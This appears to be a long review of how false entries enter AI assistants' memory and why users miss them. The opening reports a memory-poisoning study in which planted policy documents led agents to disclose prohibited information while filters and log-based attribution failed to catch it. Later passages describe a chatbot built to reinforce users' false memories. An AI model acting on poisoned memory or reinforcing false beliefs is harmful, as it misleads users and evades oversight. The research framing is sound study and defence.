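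For 65 of the false documents, adding the document raised the rate at which the prohibited information appeared by an average of 69 percentage points with the main model, and by 51 to 64 points with four others. The researchers excluded the other five documents because the main model already disclosed so much without them that adding them could make no measurable difference. The false policy affected all three agents in 34% of the 65 cases, two agents in 40% and one in 26%.

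Safety filters gave little warning. AprielGuard, a filter whose training covered memory poisoning, flagged nothing in 508 checks. The paper's abstract reports that all four filters flagged nothing, but its detailed results show that two general-purpose filters flagged 20% and 30% of the final outputs. Those two seldom flagged the document, however.

Ahad and colleagues then took 64 cases of confirmed harm and applied published methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure from its logs. One method identified the model as the cause in all 64. The researchers also give a formal argument for why this can happen. A misaligned agent with a clean memory could produce the same logs as any agent with a poisoned memory, so someone who has only the logs can't tell the two apart.

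The result of 64 out of 64 doesn't show whether the method can distinguish memory poisoning from a fault in the model. Memory poisoning was the true cause in every case, so a method that always blamed the model would get the same score. The test also needed cases in which the model really was at fault. The abstract calls the 64 cases "documented failures", but all of them took place in a laboratory, with open models that were small by current standards.

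The formal argument also applies only to the logs, and an investigator can examine the memory store as well. Ahad and colleagues developed a counterfactual test to find the memory entry that changed the output. It identified the responsible entry in 87.5% of cases and raised no false alarms.

The agents' reasoning contained a clue too. In 59 of the 65 cases, the main model cited the false document as its authority for including the prohibited information. An investigator with access to that reasoning could find the document but could not learn from the store who had uploaded it, because the store kept no record of where each document came from. Ahad and colleagues write that three widely used agent frameworks also keep no such record by default.

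## Why people stop remembering what they have stored

In the penicillin example, the user can correct the assistant only if they remember that the sister was guessing. People tend to make less effort to remember what they have stored elsewhere, so saving a fact can leave them less able to check it later. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with word lists, computer files and reminders, so it applies to assistants' memories only by analogy.

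### Replacing a memory or keeping both

Cognitive offloading means using an external store or tool to reduce what one has to remember or work out. An external store can be a shopping list, a calendar or an assistant's memory.

People can use an external record in two ways. In substitutive offloading, they rely on the record and make little effort to remember its contents. In duplicative offloading, they also keep the information in their own memory. Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, take this distinction from the psychologist Evan Risko and colleagues. Dupre and Ball compare substitutive offloading to moving a file to the cloud to free up space, and duplicative offloading to backing it up while keeping a local copy.

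Forgetting what was stored matters when the record is wrong. If someone asks an assistant to remember that their passport expires in May, and the assistant stores March, they can notice the error only if they still remember the correct month.

### Trust, reliance and complacency

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will be right, while reliance is the behaviour of using what the system supplies. A person in a hurry may rely on an answer without trusting it much. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants, and under-reliance means rejecting output that deserves acceptance. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) traces both ideas to earlier research on automation, which called them misuse and disuse.

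That research also describes two ways people fail to catch a machine's errors. The first is automation bias, which Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, defines as giving too much weight to an automated recommendation, sometimes against contrary evidence or one's own correct judgment. A user shows this bias if they correctly remember that their sister was unsure whether she had an allergy, but discard that memory when they read "since your sister is allergic." The second is complacency, which means checking an automated system too seldom and missing its failures as a result. A user who never looks through the stored entries may be complacent.

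Whether that user is complacent depends on how much checking would have been worthwhile. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) find it somewhat circular to infer complacency from a missed error, as some researchers do. The alternative is to compare how often a person checks with how often they ideally should.

Merritt and colleagues also review evidence that people check highly reliable systems less, mainly when other work competes for their attention. In one study, reliability affected complacency when operators had several tasks but not when they had only one. Workload can also draw operators' attention away from a system they don't trust, so a lack of checking doesn't prove that they trust it.

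### When promised reminders don't appear

Dupre and Ball tested whether people stop thinking about a task once they expect a reminder. They had 320 students sort strings of letters into words and non-words. When certain words appeared, the students also had to remember to press the space bar and type the word's partner, such as MANOR for DUNE. Each of the two sessions had four such pairs.

The word pairs appeared only in the second half of a session. During the first half, the computer interrupted four times to ask whether the student was thinking about the sorting, the pairs or something else.

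In the first session, two groups expected reminders and received them as word pairs at the top of the screen. A third group heard nothing about reminders and got none. In the second session, the researchers gave everyone new pairs. They told one reminder group that reminders were certain to appear and the other that there was a 50% chance, then withheld them from about half of the students in both reminder groups.

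The table shows the percentage of word pairs that students completed correctly in the second session.

| What students expected | Reminders shown | Reminders withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders for certain | 76 | 15 |
| A 50% chance of reminders | 75 | 21 |
| No reminders | 24 | 29 |

The students in the bottom row never had reminders, so their two figures come from separate samples that the researchers treated alike.

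Reminders roughly tripled accuracy when they appeared. When they didn't, scores were lower the more firmly students had expected them, but only one of the three paired comparisons was statistically significant. Students who had been certain of reminders did worse than those who never had them (p = 0.045). The Bayes factor was 2.78, meaning that the results were 2.78 times as likely if a real difference existed as if none did, and Dupre and Ball treat values below 3 as inconclusive. The 50% group did not differ reliably from the students without reminders (p = 0.309) or from those who had been certain of them (p = 0.609).

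With only four pairs per session, the gap between 29% and 15% is about half a pair per student. The two samples without reminders also differed by five points, although both received the same treatment.

The evidence about what students were thinking is much stronger. When interrupted in the second session, students who were certain of getting reminders were thinking about the word pairs about 15% of the time, compared with 31% in the 50% group and 40% among those without reminders. The Bayes factor for the difference between the certain group and those without reminders was over 1,000.

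In the first session, the groups had not differed reliably, even though two of them expected reminders. Dupre and Ball conclude that people need experience of reliable reminders before they stop keeping a task in mind. The gap widened in the second session partly because the certain group thought about the pairs less, but more because students without reminders thought about them more.

The experiment gives good evidence that students who trusted the reminders thought less about the task, but weak evidence that they ended up worse off than if they had never had reminders. Their scores may also have been low because they were waiting for a reminder as their cue to act. The delay was short, and the researchers supplied the reminders, whereas people usually set their own. The students could also see that no reminder had appeared, but an assistant with a false entry answers as usual, so its user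 gets no such warning.

### Does saving something make people forget it?

Much of this research follows a 2011 paper in *Science* by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, which reported four experiments. It found that people recalled less information when they expected to have access to it later, but were better at recalling where to find it. This became known as the Google effect.

One of the four experiments, which tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of the internet, has failed to replicate. Participants answered easy or hard questions and then named the colours of printed words. They were slower to name the colours of computer-related words, especially after hard questions, which suggested that the words were distracting them.

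A large project repeated this experiment with 234 people and found no significant effect. This was one of 8 replications that failed out of 21 attempted on prominent studies, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). Sparrow objected that the replication repeated words, changed a memory task that ran alongside the colour naming, and used outdated computer terms.

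In *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, Hesselmann (2020) tested for the effect again with a design that addressed these objections. Among the 89 people analysed, the results were five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. After hard questions, participants took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 milliseconds to respond to ordinary ones.

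These failures don't count against the finding about recall, because the colour-naming experiment didn't test whether saving lowers recall. Schooler and Storm (2021) tested this in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*. They replicated the effect when a practice phase had shown participants that saving worked, but found no evidence of it when practice had shown saving to be unreliable. Reliability seems to matter here, as it did for thoughts about the word pairs.

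#### How much people lose

Later experiments measure the loss by building up people's trust in a store and then taking the store away. In a typical design, participants write down lists of words and use them in the first few tests. The researchers then give a test without the list, but warn only some participants that this will happen. Those who expected to have the list recall the words much less well than those who were warned.

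The loss is smaller when people only have to recognise what they saw. Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues (2025), in *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?*, asked participants to pick out studied words from a mixture of old and new ones. Across five experiments, recognition was only slightly worse when participants expected to have the list. They also spent less time studying in that condition, which explained only part of the loss.

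Checking whether an assistant's entry looks right is more like recognition than recall, so people may be better at it than the recall experiments suggest. But a false entry can differ from the truth by a single detail, which is probably harder to spot than a new word. Experiments that alter the stored record test more directly whether people notice such errors.

Remembering the general idea of what they stored could also help people notice a wrong entry, but they don't always remember even that. In earlier studies, people who relied on a list forgot individual words but remembered its overall theme. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, used a longer list of 48 words from eight categories. People who expected to have the list remembered less about both the words and the categories. An assistant's memory also covers many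 subjects, so users may not remember its general contents.

People can offset much of the loss by trying to learn the material. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, had people copy arrangements of 12 pictures that they could look back at as often as they liked. A two-second wait before each look led people to hold more in their heads. They copied less well but remembered more in a later surprise test. In another experiment, the researchers forced some participants to rely on the display as much as possible but told them in advance about the test. These participants made up almost all of the loss.

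People can forget what they have saved even when they aren't relying on the record, perhaps because saving makes them pay less attention. Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman (2025), in *The cost of saving*, showed students works of art and later asked them to pick each one out from two similar images. Students recognised 76% of the works they had only viewed, 63% of those they had photographed and 54% of those they had captured in a screenshot. They didn't know that a test was coming, so they had little reason to rely on the images. An earlier study found that taking a photograph harmed memory even when the photograph was deleted immediately.

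### The case for offloading

People usually do much better with a store than without one, as long as it works. Boldt, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, gave 600 people a demanding task that involved remembering several delayed actions. Participants were right 96.1% of the time with reminders and 59.2% without. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 70% with reminders, which makes the benefit look somewhat larger.

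A review of many such experiments, *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026), found that offloading improved performance more when researchers required it than when people could choose whether to do it. Offloading also narrowed the differences in performance between people.

Saving one thing can also help people learn another. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) replicated an earlier finding that people remember new material better after saving what they studied before it. In one of its three experiments, saving words also made people remember those words less well.

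### Why people set more reminders than they need

Reminders help, but people often choose them when their own memory would serve them better. Researchers measure this with a task in which participants drag numbered circles off the screen in order. A few circles briefly change colour when they appear, to show which edge they must later be dragged to. Participants can either remember the edge or immediately move the circle close to it as a reminder.

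A correct answer from memory always earns 10 points, while one with a reminder earns fewer, and the number varies. The two choices are equally good when a reminder is worth

10 × (accuracy from memory) / (accuracy with reminders)

points. Someone who is right 60% of the time from memory and 100% with reminders should use reminders when they pay more than 6 points and memory when they pay less. A person who still chooses reminders at 5 points is using them too much.

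In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026), people without training should have switched to reminders at an average of 6.7 points, but they switched at 5.1. They also underestimated their memory, predicting they would get 47% right without reminders when they got 65%.

Low confidence in one's own memory appears to cause some of this excess. Ngai and Gilbert had another group predict their scores on five practice rounds and then told them how they had done. Their predictions were more accurate, and the gap between their ideal and actual switching points halved, from 1.6 to 0.8. The effect replicated in a second experiment with 416 people, where making predictions without feedback didn't help.

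Confidence explains only part of why people use too many reminders, because those who received feedback still used too many. Some of the excess probably comes from a wish to avoid effort. Boldt and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.2) between confidence and excess reminders. In the same study, people with more compulsive traits tended instead to be overconfident and to use fewer reminders.

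*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites research showing that people weigh their confidence in an external aid against their confidence in themselves. Substitutive offloading, in which people store information instead of remembering it, is therefore most likely when they doubt their own memory and trust the store.

"More than they need" here means only that people earned fewer points than they could have. In everyday life, an extra reminder is often sensible, because setting one takes a few seconds and forgetting an appointment may have much worse consequences.

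### When relying on a store is rational

Whether to keep a fact in mind as well as in a store depends on how often each fails and how much an error costs. Suppose that the store fails 2% of the time and a person's own memory fails 40% of the time, close to the rate that Boldt and colleagues found. Remembering the fact takes one minute of effort, and saving it takes almost none. If L is the cost of a mistake, also in minutes, the expected costs are:

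- memory alone: 1 + 0.4L
- store alone: 0.02L
- both: 1 + (0.02 × 0.4)L = 1 + 0.008L

The table applies these formulas to a poor restaurant choice, which wastes 20 minutes, and to a serious medical error, which does harm equivalent to losing 10,000 minutes.

| Strategy | Restaurant choice (minutes) | Medical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 9 | 4,001 |
| Store alone | 0.4 | 200 |
| Both | 1.2 | 81 |

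It is rational to rely on the store for the restaurant details and forget them. The medical fact is best kept both in the store and in memory, even though the person's memory is far less reliable than the store. The two strategies break even when a mistake would waste about 83 minutes.

This calculation assumes that the store and the person fail independently, and that a person who remembers the fact always catches the store's failure. The first assumption does not hold if the person gave the assistant a wrong fact and also remembers it wrongly. The second is reasonable for a missing reminder but optimistic for a false entry. If people caught only half of the failures they could catch, the break-even point would rise to about 167 minutes.

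A person also has to know how often the store fails, which is hard to learn from experience when failures are rare. With a 2% failure rate, a user has about a 36% chance of having no failures in 50 uses (0.98⁵⁰). A false entry that nobody notices looks like a success, so the store can seem more reliable than it is.

### How people rely on generative AI

Recent experiments with AI assistants mostly measure whether people accept advice, not whether they check stored memories. Ren gave 342 students reasoning and information-evaluation tasks. Those with access to ChatGPT first answered alone, then consulted it before giving a final answer. They accepted 62.4% of its incorrect recommendations. A brief prompt to reflect before the final answer lowered this to 39.7%.

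A sensible person will sometimes accept wrong advice, which Ren counts as over-reliance. If a system is right 95% of the time and its errors are impossible to spot, the best policy may be to accept everything. The effect of the prompt is more informative than the 62.4% because it shows that at least some of the errors were avoidable. Students who reflected rejected more bad advice without rejecting ChatGPT's help altogether.

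*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from Aalto University, reports that most participants rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question and often accepted its answer without checking. One of the researchers concludes that users "blindly trusted the system". This behaviour shows that participants relied on ChatGPT, but not necessarily that they trusted it, since people may accept an answer they doubt if checking it seems too much work.

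Incentives can change how much people rely on AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received wrong AI advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", gave more wrong answers, and felt more confident in them. When they earned money for accuracy, they relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. They could still use their own judgment, but were less willing to when little was at stake.

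AI support can also make people worse at judging their own accuracy, a skill they need to decide when to check. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with different kinds of help. Confidence matched accuracy best among people with no help. Those who got help with judgment became overconfident, while those who got help with both memory and judgment became underconfident. Underconfidence leads people to use reminders more. If it also leads them to use an AI more, an assistant that helps with both memory and judgment could make its users more dependent on it even when their decisions are sound.

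## Why people miss changes in their stored records

A person who has forgotten a fact can look it up, but they then have to decide whether the record is what they originally stored, which is a separate question from whether it is true. This is called the endorsement problem, a term that Risko, Kelly and colleagues take from earlier work by Arango-Muñoz. Their paper *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (2019) explains why people might do badly at it. People who rely on a record often remember less to compare it with, and they know this about themselves. When a line in their own notes seems unfamiliar, they can assume they forgot writing it, and they are usually right because files rarely change by themselves.

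### How people judge where something came from

Deciding whether a line is one's own requires source monitoring. Most of the language models tested earlier also did this badly after a delay. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main psychological account of how people do it. They infer where a memory came from using its details, such as what they saw or heard, when and where it happened, and what they were thinking through at the time. If those details are too faint, they rely on how familiar the item is and how easy it is to read, so text that reads smoothly can feel like something they wrote themselves. A typical entry in an assistant's memory is a short, plain sentence about the user's life, so it is familiar and easy to read whether or not it is right.

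Zindulka and colleagues tested how well people remember what they did with a chatbot's help. They asked 184 people for ideas on eight problems, such as plastic in the oceans, and then for a sentence explaining each idea. Participants used the chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen.

Participants accepted 27% of the unseen sentences as ones they had worked on. They accepted 39% of those about a problem they had tackled and 18% of those about a new one. The researchers had deliberately made the sentences on known problems distinctive. For example, one proposed collecting plastic with a genetically modified kelp called AquaClean. Familiarity with the subject seems to have outweighed this distinctiveness, although the two sets of sentences also differed in other ways.

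People also claimed ideas that weren't entirely theirs. When they had used the chatbot for the idea but written the sentence alone, they correctly reported its part in the idea only 38% of the time, whereas they were right 92% of the time when they had done everything alone. Writing the sentence may have made the idea feel like their own. If so, a user who has edited or acted on an assistant's suggestion could later mistake it for something they had told the assistant.

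### The altered word lists

Risko and colleagues tested endorsement directly in three experiments with students in Canada. In the first, 72 students heard lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed each word into a computer file. The screen then went dark, and they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. With the file back on the screen, they wrote down the words they had heard and rated their confidence in each. The file was accurate for three lists, but on the fourth, a researcher added a word to it while the student was counting.

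Every student wrote down the added word. This overstates how many were fooled, because students had nothing to lose by copying the whole file, and 19 of the 72 gave the word a confidence rating of zero. When the researchers asked whether anything stood out in the final list, 36% of students clearly described the addition if the word was at the top, but only 8% did if it was in the middle. The researchers then said that the list might contain an added word and asked students to pick it out. 53% chose correctly if the word was at the top and 28% if it was in the middle, while about 5% would have done so by guessing.

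The second experiment, with 40 students, had similar results. In the third, 120 students judged the words one at a time, which removed the temptation to copy. With the file still available, they accepted the added word 78% of the time and genuine words 98% of the time. In a later test without the file, they accepted completely new words only 4% of the time. So they could usually reject a word they hadn't heard, but they usually accepted one that appeared in their own file.

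In all three experiments, the students were less confident about the added word than about genuine ones. Even those who accepted it tended to take longer over it.

### What a notice or a warning changed

In *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) looked for conditions that make people harder to fool. In the first experiment, they added a word to the fourth list, told participants which word it was, and then altered the fifth list. The second experiment followed the same steps, but the researchers told only half of the participants about the added word. In the third, they warned half of the participants that the file would not be available for the next list, then gave it to them anyway with a word added.

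People in the second and third experiments were also told to leave out any word they thought was not on the original list, so copying everything would have broken the instructions. The table compares the added word with the genuine word just before it.

| Condition | Added word accepted (%) | Genuine word accepted (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (32 people), before the notice | 94 | 100 | 6 |
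| Experiment 1, after the notice | 72 | 100 | 28 |
| Experiment 2 (160 people), no notice, fourth list | 65 | 94 | 29 |
| Experiment 2, no notice, fifth list | 58 | 88 | 30 |
| Experiment 2, before the notice | 78 | 93 | 15 |
| Experiment 2, after the notice | 41 | 90 | 49 |
| Experiment 3 (160 people), no warning | 66 | 94 | 28 |
| Experiment 3, warning | 44 | 91 | 47 |

The gap between the two acceptance rates measures how well people told the added word from the genuine ones. With the notice, people became better at rejecting the added word and still accepted nearly all the genuine ones. If the notice had made them suspicious of the whole file, both rates would have fallen.

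In the second experiment, the fall from 78% to 41% probably exaggerates the effect of the notice, because the group that received it happened to start with a higher rate than the other group. On the fifth list alone, the two groups differed by 17 points. Even so, two people in five accepted a false word minutes after learning that someone had tampered with their file.

The warning probably worked by giving people a reason to learn the words, so they remembered more to compare with the file. They reported relying more on their own memory, unlike those who received the notice. The notice may have mainly made people read the file more carefully.

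Pereira and colleagues suggest that people accept an unfamiliar word either because its place in the file counts in its favour or because they demand less evidence from a file that has been reliable. A simple formula can express both ideas. Let f be how familiar the word feels, b the credit it gets for being in the file, and t the evidence the person requires. The person accepts the word if

f + b ≥ t

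A notice of tampering lowers b or raises t. Either change leads people to reject words with a low f, which after a minute's delay are mostly the false ones. But after several months, genuine entries may feel unfamiliar too, and greater caution would then lead people to reject those as well. There was a hint of this even in the second of the short experiments, where people who caught the added word on the fourth list had accepted only 80% of the genuine words on the three earlier lists, compared with 93% for everyone else.

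### Being misled by a record and remembering its content

A person can act on a false record without coming to remember what it says, and correcting the record is then enough to correct their mistake. If they have come to remember the false content, they may still be mistaken after the record is corrected.

*Hallucinating with AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, gives the example of a man called Otto, who relies on an AI model to support his memory. If the model loses access to his past conversations and answers his questions with popular places in New York instead, Otto may come to misremember his own past as well as pick up a false belief about the city.

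Risko and colleagues looked for such memories in their second and third experiments. The students counted backwards for another 30 seconds and then judged, without the file, whether each word had been on the final list. The table shows how often they said yes.

| Type of word | Experiment 2 (%) | Experiment 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine word from the final list | 66 | 70 |
| Word added to the file | 60 | 48 |
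| Word from the previous list | 40 | 35 |
| Word from the first list | 16 | 18 |
| New word | 2.5 | 4 |

About half of the students thought they had heard the added word. In the second experiment, 40% said it had "definitely" been on the list, and in the third, 33% did.

Some of this is confusion about where the students had seen the word. They had just read it in the file, and they made a similar mistake with words from the previous list more than a third of the time. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the difference between added words and words from the previous list was not statistically significant in either experiment. Some students may also have reasoned that the word must have been on the list because it was in their file, without remembering it.

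Rejecting the false word only partly protected students. In the third experiment, about a quarter of those who had rejected it with the file in front of them said shortly afterwards that it had been on the list, compared with 54% of those who had accepted it.

Pereira and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which Scoboria and colleagues told people that a certain childhood event was common and that forgetting such events was normal. This made people more likely to believe that the event had happened to them, but it did not give them a memory of it. An assistant's memory could have a similar effect, since it contains a claim that something happened and gives the user an obvious reason for not remembering it.

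### AI-edited images and misleading chatbots

In experiments, other AI-generated material has also changed what people report remembering. For *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a set of 24 photographs. After a two-minute game of Pac-Man, each participant saw a second set and then answered questions about the originals. For some groups, AI had edited half of the photographs in the second set, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression.

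People who saw the original photographs again answered 19% of the questions about them wrongly, compared with 31% for people who saw the edited versions and 39% for people who saw AI-generated videos made from them. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory, including guesses, so only the increases over the first group can be attributed to the changes, about 12 percentage points for the edited photographs and 20 for the videos. Participants knew that the second set was "filtered", and a label marked it as enhanced by AI. The label didn't prevent the errors, but because every group saw it, we can't tell from the study whether it reduced them.

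Conversation may have a stronger effect than text alone. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Most participants then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail, such as that the robbers came by car. Some answered in a survey, some in a chat with a scripted chatbot, and others in a chat with a generative chatbot that agreed with their answers and elaborated on them. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people later reported as true.

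| Condition | Immediately (%) | A week later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 11 | 20 |
| Survey | 22 | 29 |
| Scripted chatbot | 27 | 28 |
| Generative chatbot | 36 | 37 |

The 36% is the share of false details that users accepted, although the paper at one point describes it as the share of users who were misled. The gap between the generative chatbot group and the control group narrowed from 26 to 16 percentage points during the week because the control group made more errors. Chan and colleagues designed the chatbot to reinforce mistakes, so its rate doesn't measure how often users accept false details from an ordinary assistant.

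A stored entry is more like a written summary than a conversation, and the evidence that misleading summaries cause false memories is weaker than the evidence for misleading conversations. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. The paper's abstract states that the misleading summary also increased them, but *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that this increase was too small to rule out chance. With only 36 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

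### Do these results apply to assistants?

In some ways, an assistant's users are in a worse position than the students, who had typed every word themselves about a minute earlier. Dash, Das and colleagues detected no user request behind 96% of the entries that ChatGPT saved, so many users may not know that an entry exists. The assistant also often words entries itself, so an unfamiliar phrase gives users who read them no reason for suspicion.

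Some entries come from material that the user has never seen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* that OpenClaw agents routinely check email and other sources in the background and, by default, hide these checks from the chat. The user then has no original to compare the entry with and can only ask whether it is true.

The delay is also much longer with an assistant. Risko and colleagues expect their experiments to underestimate the problem in everyday life, where months may pass before someone consults a record. They cite earlier evidence that people become more open to misleading information as time passes after an event.

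On the other hand, the students could check a word only against their memory of the list. Someone who lives in Denver can tell that "lives in Boston" is wrong without remembering what they told an assistant. Such knowledge should help people a lot in spotting a changed address, but much less in spotting a change to what a sister said about penicillin in March.

It may not cover preferences or eyewitness accounts either. In experiments on "choice blindness", people often fail to notice when a researcher secretly swaps the option they chose. Risko and colleagues also discuss a 2016 study of "memory blindness" by Cochran and colleagues, in which people reported what they had seen of a crime and later read altered versions of their own reports. The alterations influenced what they reported afterwards. The effect appears smaller than in the word-list experiments, though the two are hard to compare.

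The students also lost nothing by accepting a false word. A user would probably look harder at an entry about a drug allergy, as long as they saw the entry itself and not just an answer based on it.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, found that general distrust of AI gave readers little protection from the influence of AI-generated text. Across two experiments with 1,223 people, a one-sided article about economics, written with ChatGPT, influenced readers' reasoning whether the researchers credited it to a person or to AI. Explaining beforehand why AI-generated text can be unreliable lowered people's trust in such text but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer had no detectable effect either. Correcting the article's claims afterwards did reduce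 its influence.

The notice in the word-list experiments may have worked better because it concerned the specific file people were about to use. A user who thinks "AI makes mistakes" in general has no particular reason to doubt the entry about their sister.

The word-list results are therefore most likely to apply to entries that users never saw and can't check against their daily lives. For basic personal facts, the rates are probably too high.

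### An experiment that would decide the question

Researchers could test this by altering entries in a working assistant. Participants would first write down about 40 facts from their lives, including addresses, preferences, plans and things other people told them. The researchers would keep this list as the true record. During a month of ordinary use, they would randomly assign each fact to one of three storage methods: the participant types the entry, the assistant writes it and shows it to the participant, or the assistant writes it without showing it.

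The researchers would then change one detail in a random quarter of the entries, avoiding any change that could cause harm. The assistant would use both accurate and altered entries in its answers, and participants would mark anything that seemed wrong. Two weeks later, participants would answer questions about the same facts without the assistant. The assistant would never mention some of the facts, so the researchers could measure ordinary forgetting. In Chan's control group, forgetting doubled the error rate within a week.

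The main result would be how much more often people accepted accurate entries than altered ones. If that difference were much smaller for unseen entries than for typed ones, it would mean the word-list experiments understate the risk. If people caught nearly every change, however the assistant had stored the fact, their results would not carry over to assistants.

The later test would show whether the altered entries had changed people's memories. If participants accepted a false detail but answered correctly two weeks later, correcting the entry would be enough. If they repeated the false detail from memory, they could tell it to the assistant again after the correction, and the assistant would store it as their own statement.

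## What users believe about assistant memory and what interfaces show them

Someone who doesn't know that an assistant keeps entries has no reason to look for a false one. So what people check depends partly on their mental model, or working idea of how a system behaves. They use this model to predict what the system will do, but it is usually incomplete and can be wrong.

### Four ideas of how memory works

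Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users, mostly students in their twenties, about ChatGPT's memory. The users had four main ideas of how it works. The interviews didn't measure trust, so the last column of the table gives the mistake each idea would probably cause.

| What the user believes | What is wrong or missing | Likely mistake |
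|---|---|---|
| Memory ends with the conversation | Entries carry over to later conversations | Too much trust: the user shares things freely and never looks for a false entry |
| Memory is extra training for the model | Entries sit in a separate store, where the user can change them | Too little trust: the user withholds useful facts or thinks corrections are pointless |
| The assistant selects and summarises what matters | This is roughly right, but selecting a claim is not checking it | Too much trust, if the user assumes the assistant has verified the entry |
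| "I don't know how it works" | The user has no basis for a prediction | Either |

One participant said that memory could "only be maintained in the same dialogue window". Users who think this may open a new chat to get rid of a bad instruction. That clears the context window, but a false entry in the assistant's stored memory would remain.

The belief about training is partly right, since OpenAI may also train models on users' chats, but users can correct an entry without waiting for a new model.

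The most accurate description came from a participant who imagined ChatGPT analysing a conversation, extracting the important points and placing them in a separate "memory". This is close to what consolidation does, although "analysing" suggests a more careful process than most systems use.

Participants varied in how much they trusted assistant memory. One pointed out that people might type errors, which the assistant would then memorise uncritically. Another had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. The study had only 18 participants, so it can't show how common these beliefs are. Participants had also used several products and some early versions of ChatGPT, so a few may have been correctly describing an assistant with no lasting memory.

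### When better understanding backfires

Teaching people how memory works may not make them more careful. A similar lesson may have made people less careful in an experiment that Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) report in *From Use to Oversight*. They asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant, and deliberately put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. Half first watched a video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a longer video that also explained how it produced its suggestions.

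People who watched the longer video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. But they accepted more faulty suggestions, and their finished letters contained more errors. The researchers suggest that understanding the system gave people too much confidence in it.

The result has other possible explanations. Only 42% of the people who watched the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. The researchers found no significant effect of native language, but a study this small could easily have missed one. The longer video also explained how the assistant worked, but not how it failed. A lesson about memory might help more if it showed people some false entries.

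### Memory as evidence

Some people expect an AI's record to be more reliable than anyone's memory. *Black Mirror?* (Ma, Govers and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,053 social media comments about the Looki L1, a wearable camera that uses AI to turn short clips into a searchable archive of the wearer's life. Some English-language commenters, including one who wrote "The amount of arguments I could win," imagined such devices as "evidence machines" that would provide an objective record and expose people who lie about the past.

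These comments were reactions to a new product, so they reflect people's hopes more than their experience. A video clip is also better evidence than a text entry, although an AI summary of the clip can still be wrong.

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) proposes that an assistant's stored records give companies power over their customers. A customer forgets most of what they have told an assistant, while the company can search the records and choose which parts to bring up. In one example, a company defends a decision, such as refusing a loan, by citing old conversations that the customer has no comparable record of.

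Dorri and Zwick offer their theory's propositions for others to test. They list accuracy among the machine's advantages, but an inaccurate entry can last for years. If they are right about the imbalance, false entries become more harmful because the customer has little to dispute them with. They propose, among other remedies, giving both sides equal access to the records.

### What people want forgotten or left unsaid

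Users may also object to entries that are true. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 users in the United States who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. The incidents fell into 15 categories, including health and finances, which privacy rules often cover, but also negative self-image and emotionally vulnerable moments. Context mattered too. For example, someone may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are secretly looking for another job.

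The researchers then gave 15 people a test assistant with ordinary memory controls and asked them to deal with something they didn't want it to keep. Only three found the memory settings on their own. Seven asked the assistant to forget or stop keeping the information, and two deleted the conversation. One participant deleted both the memory entries and the conversation and still wasn't sure the information was gone.

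Participants also tried FENCE, a filter that Xu and colleagues built. Users choose categories in advance, and FENCE keeps conversations in those categories out of memory. Twelve of the 15 participants found the system's memory easier to understand with FENCE. But in a separate test, the model that sorts messages missed 18% of the category labels the researchers had assigned, and about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. FENCE also doesn't check whether information is true, so false claims in other categories can still enter memory.

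#### When to bring up a memory

In *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026), users of AI companions, which are chatbots for friendship or role-play, described a different problem, which was that companions brought up old information at the wrong moment. The researchers interviewed 14 users and based their main findings on eight. When one user asked for something iced on a hot day, the companion brought up an old instruction to avoid cold things. Another user was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" because of a low mood two days earlier.

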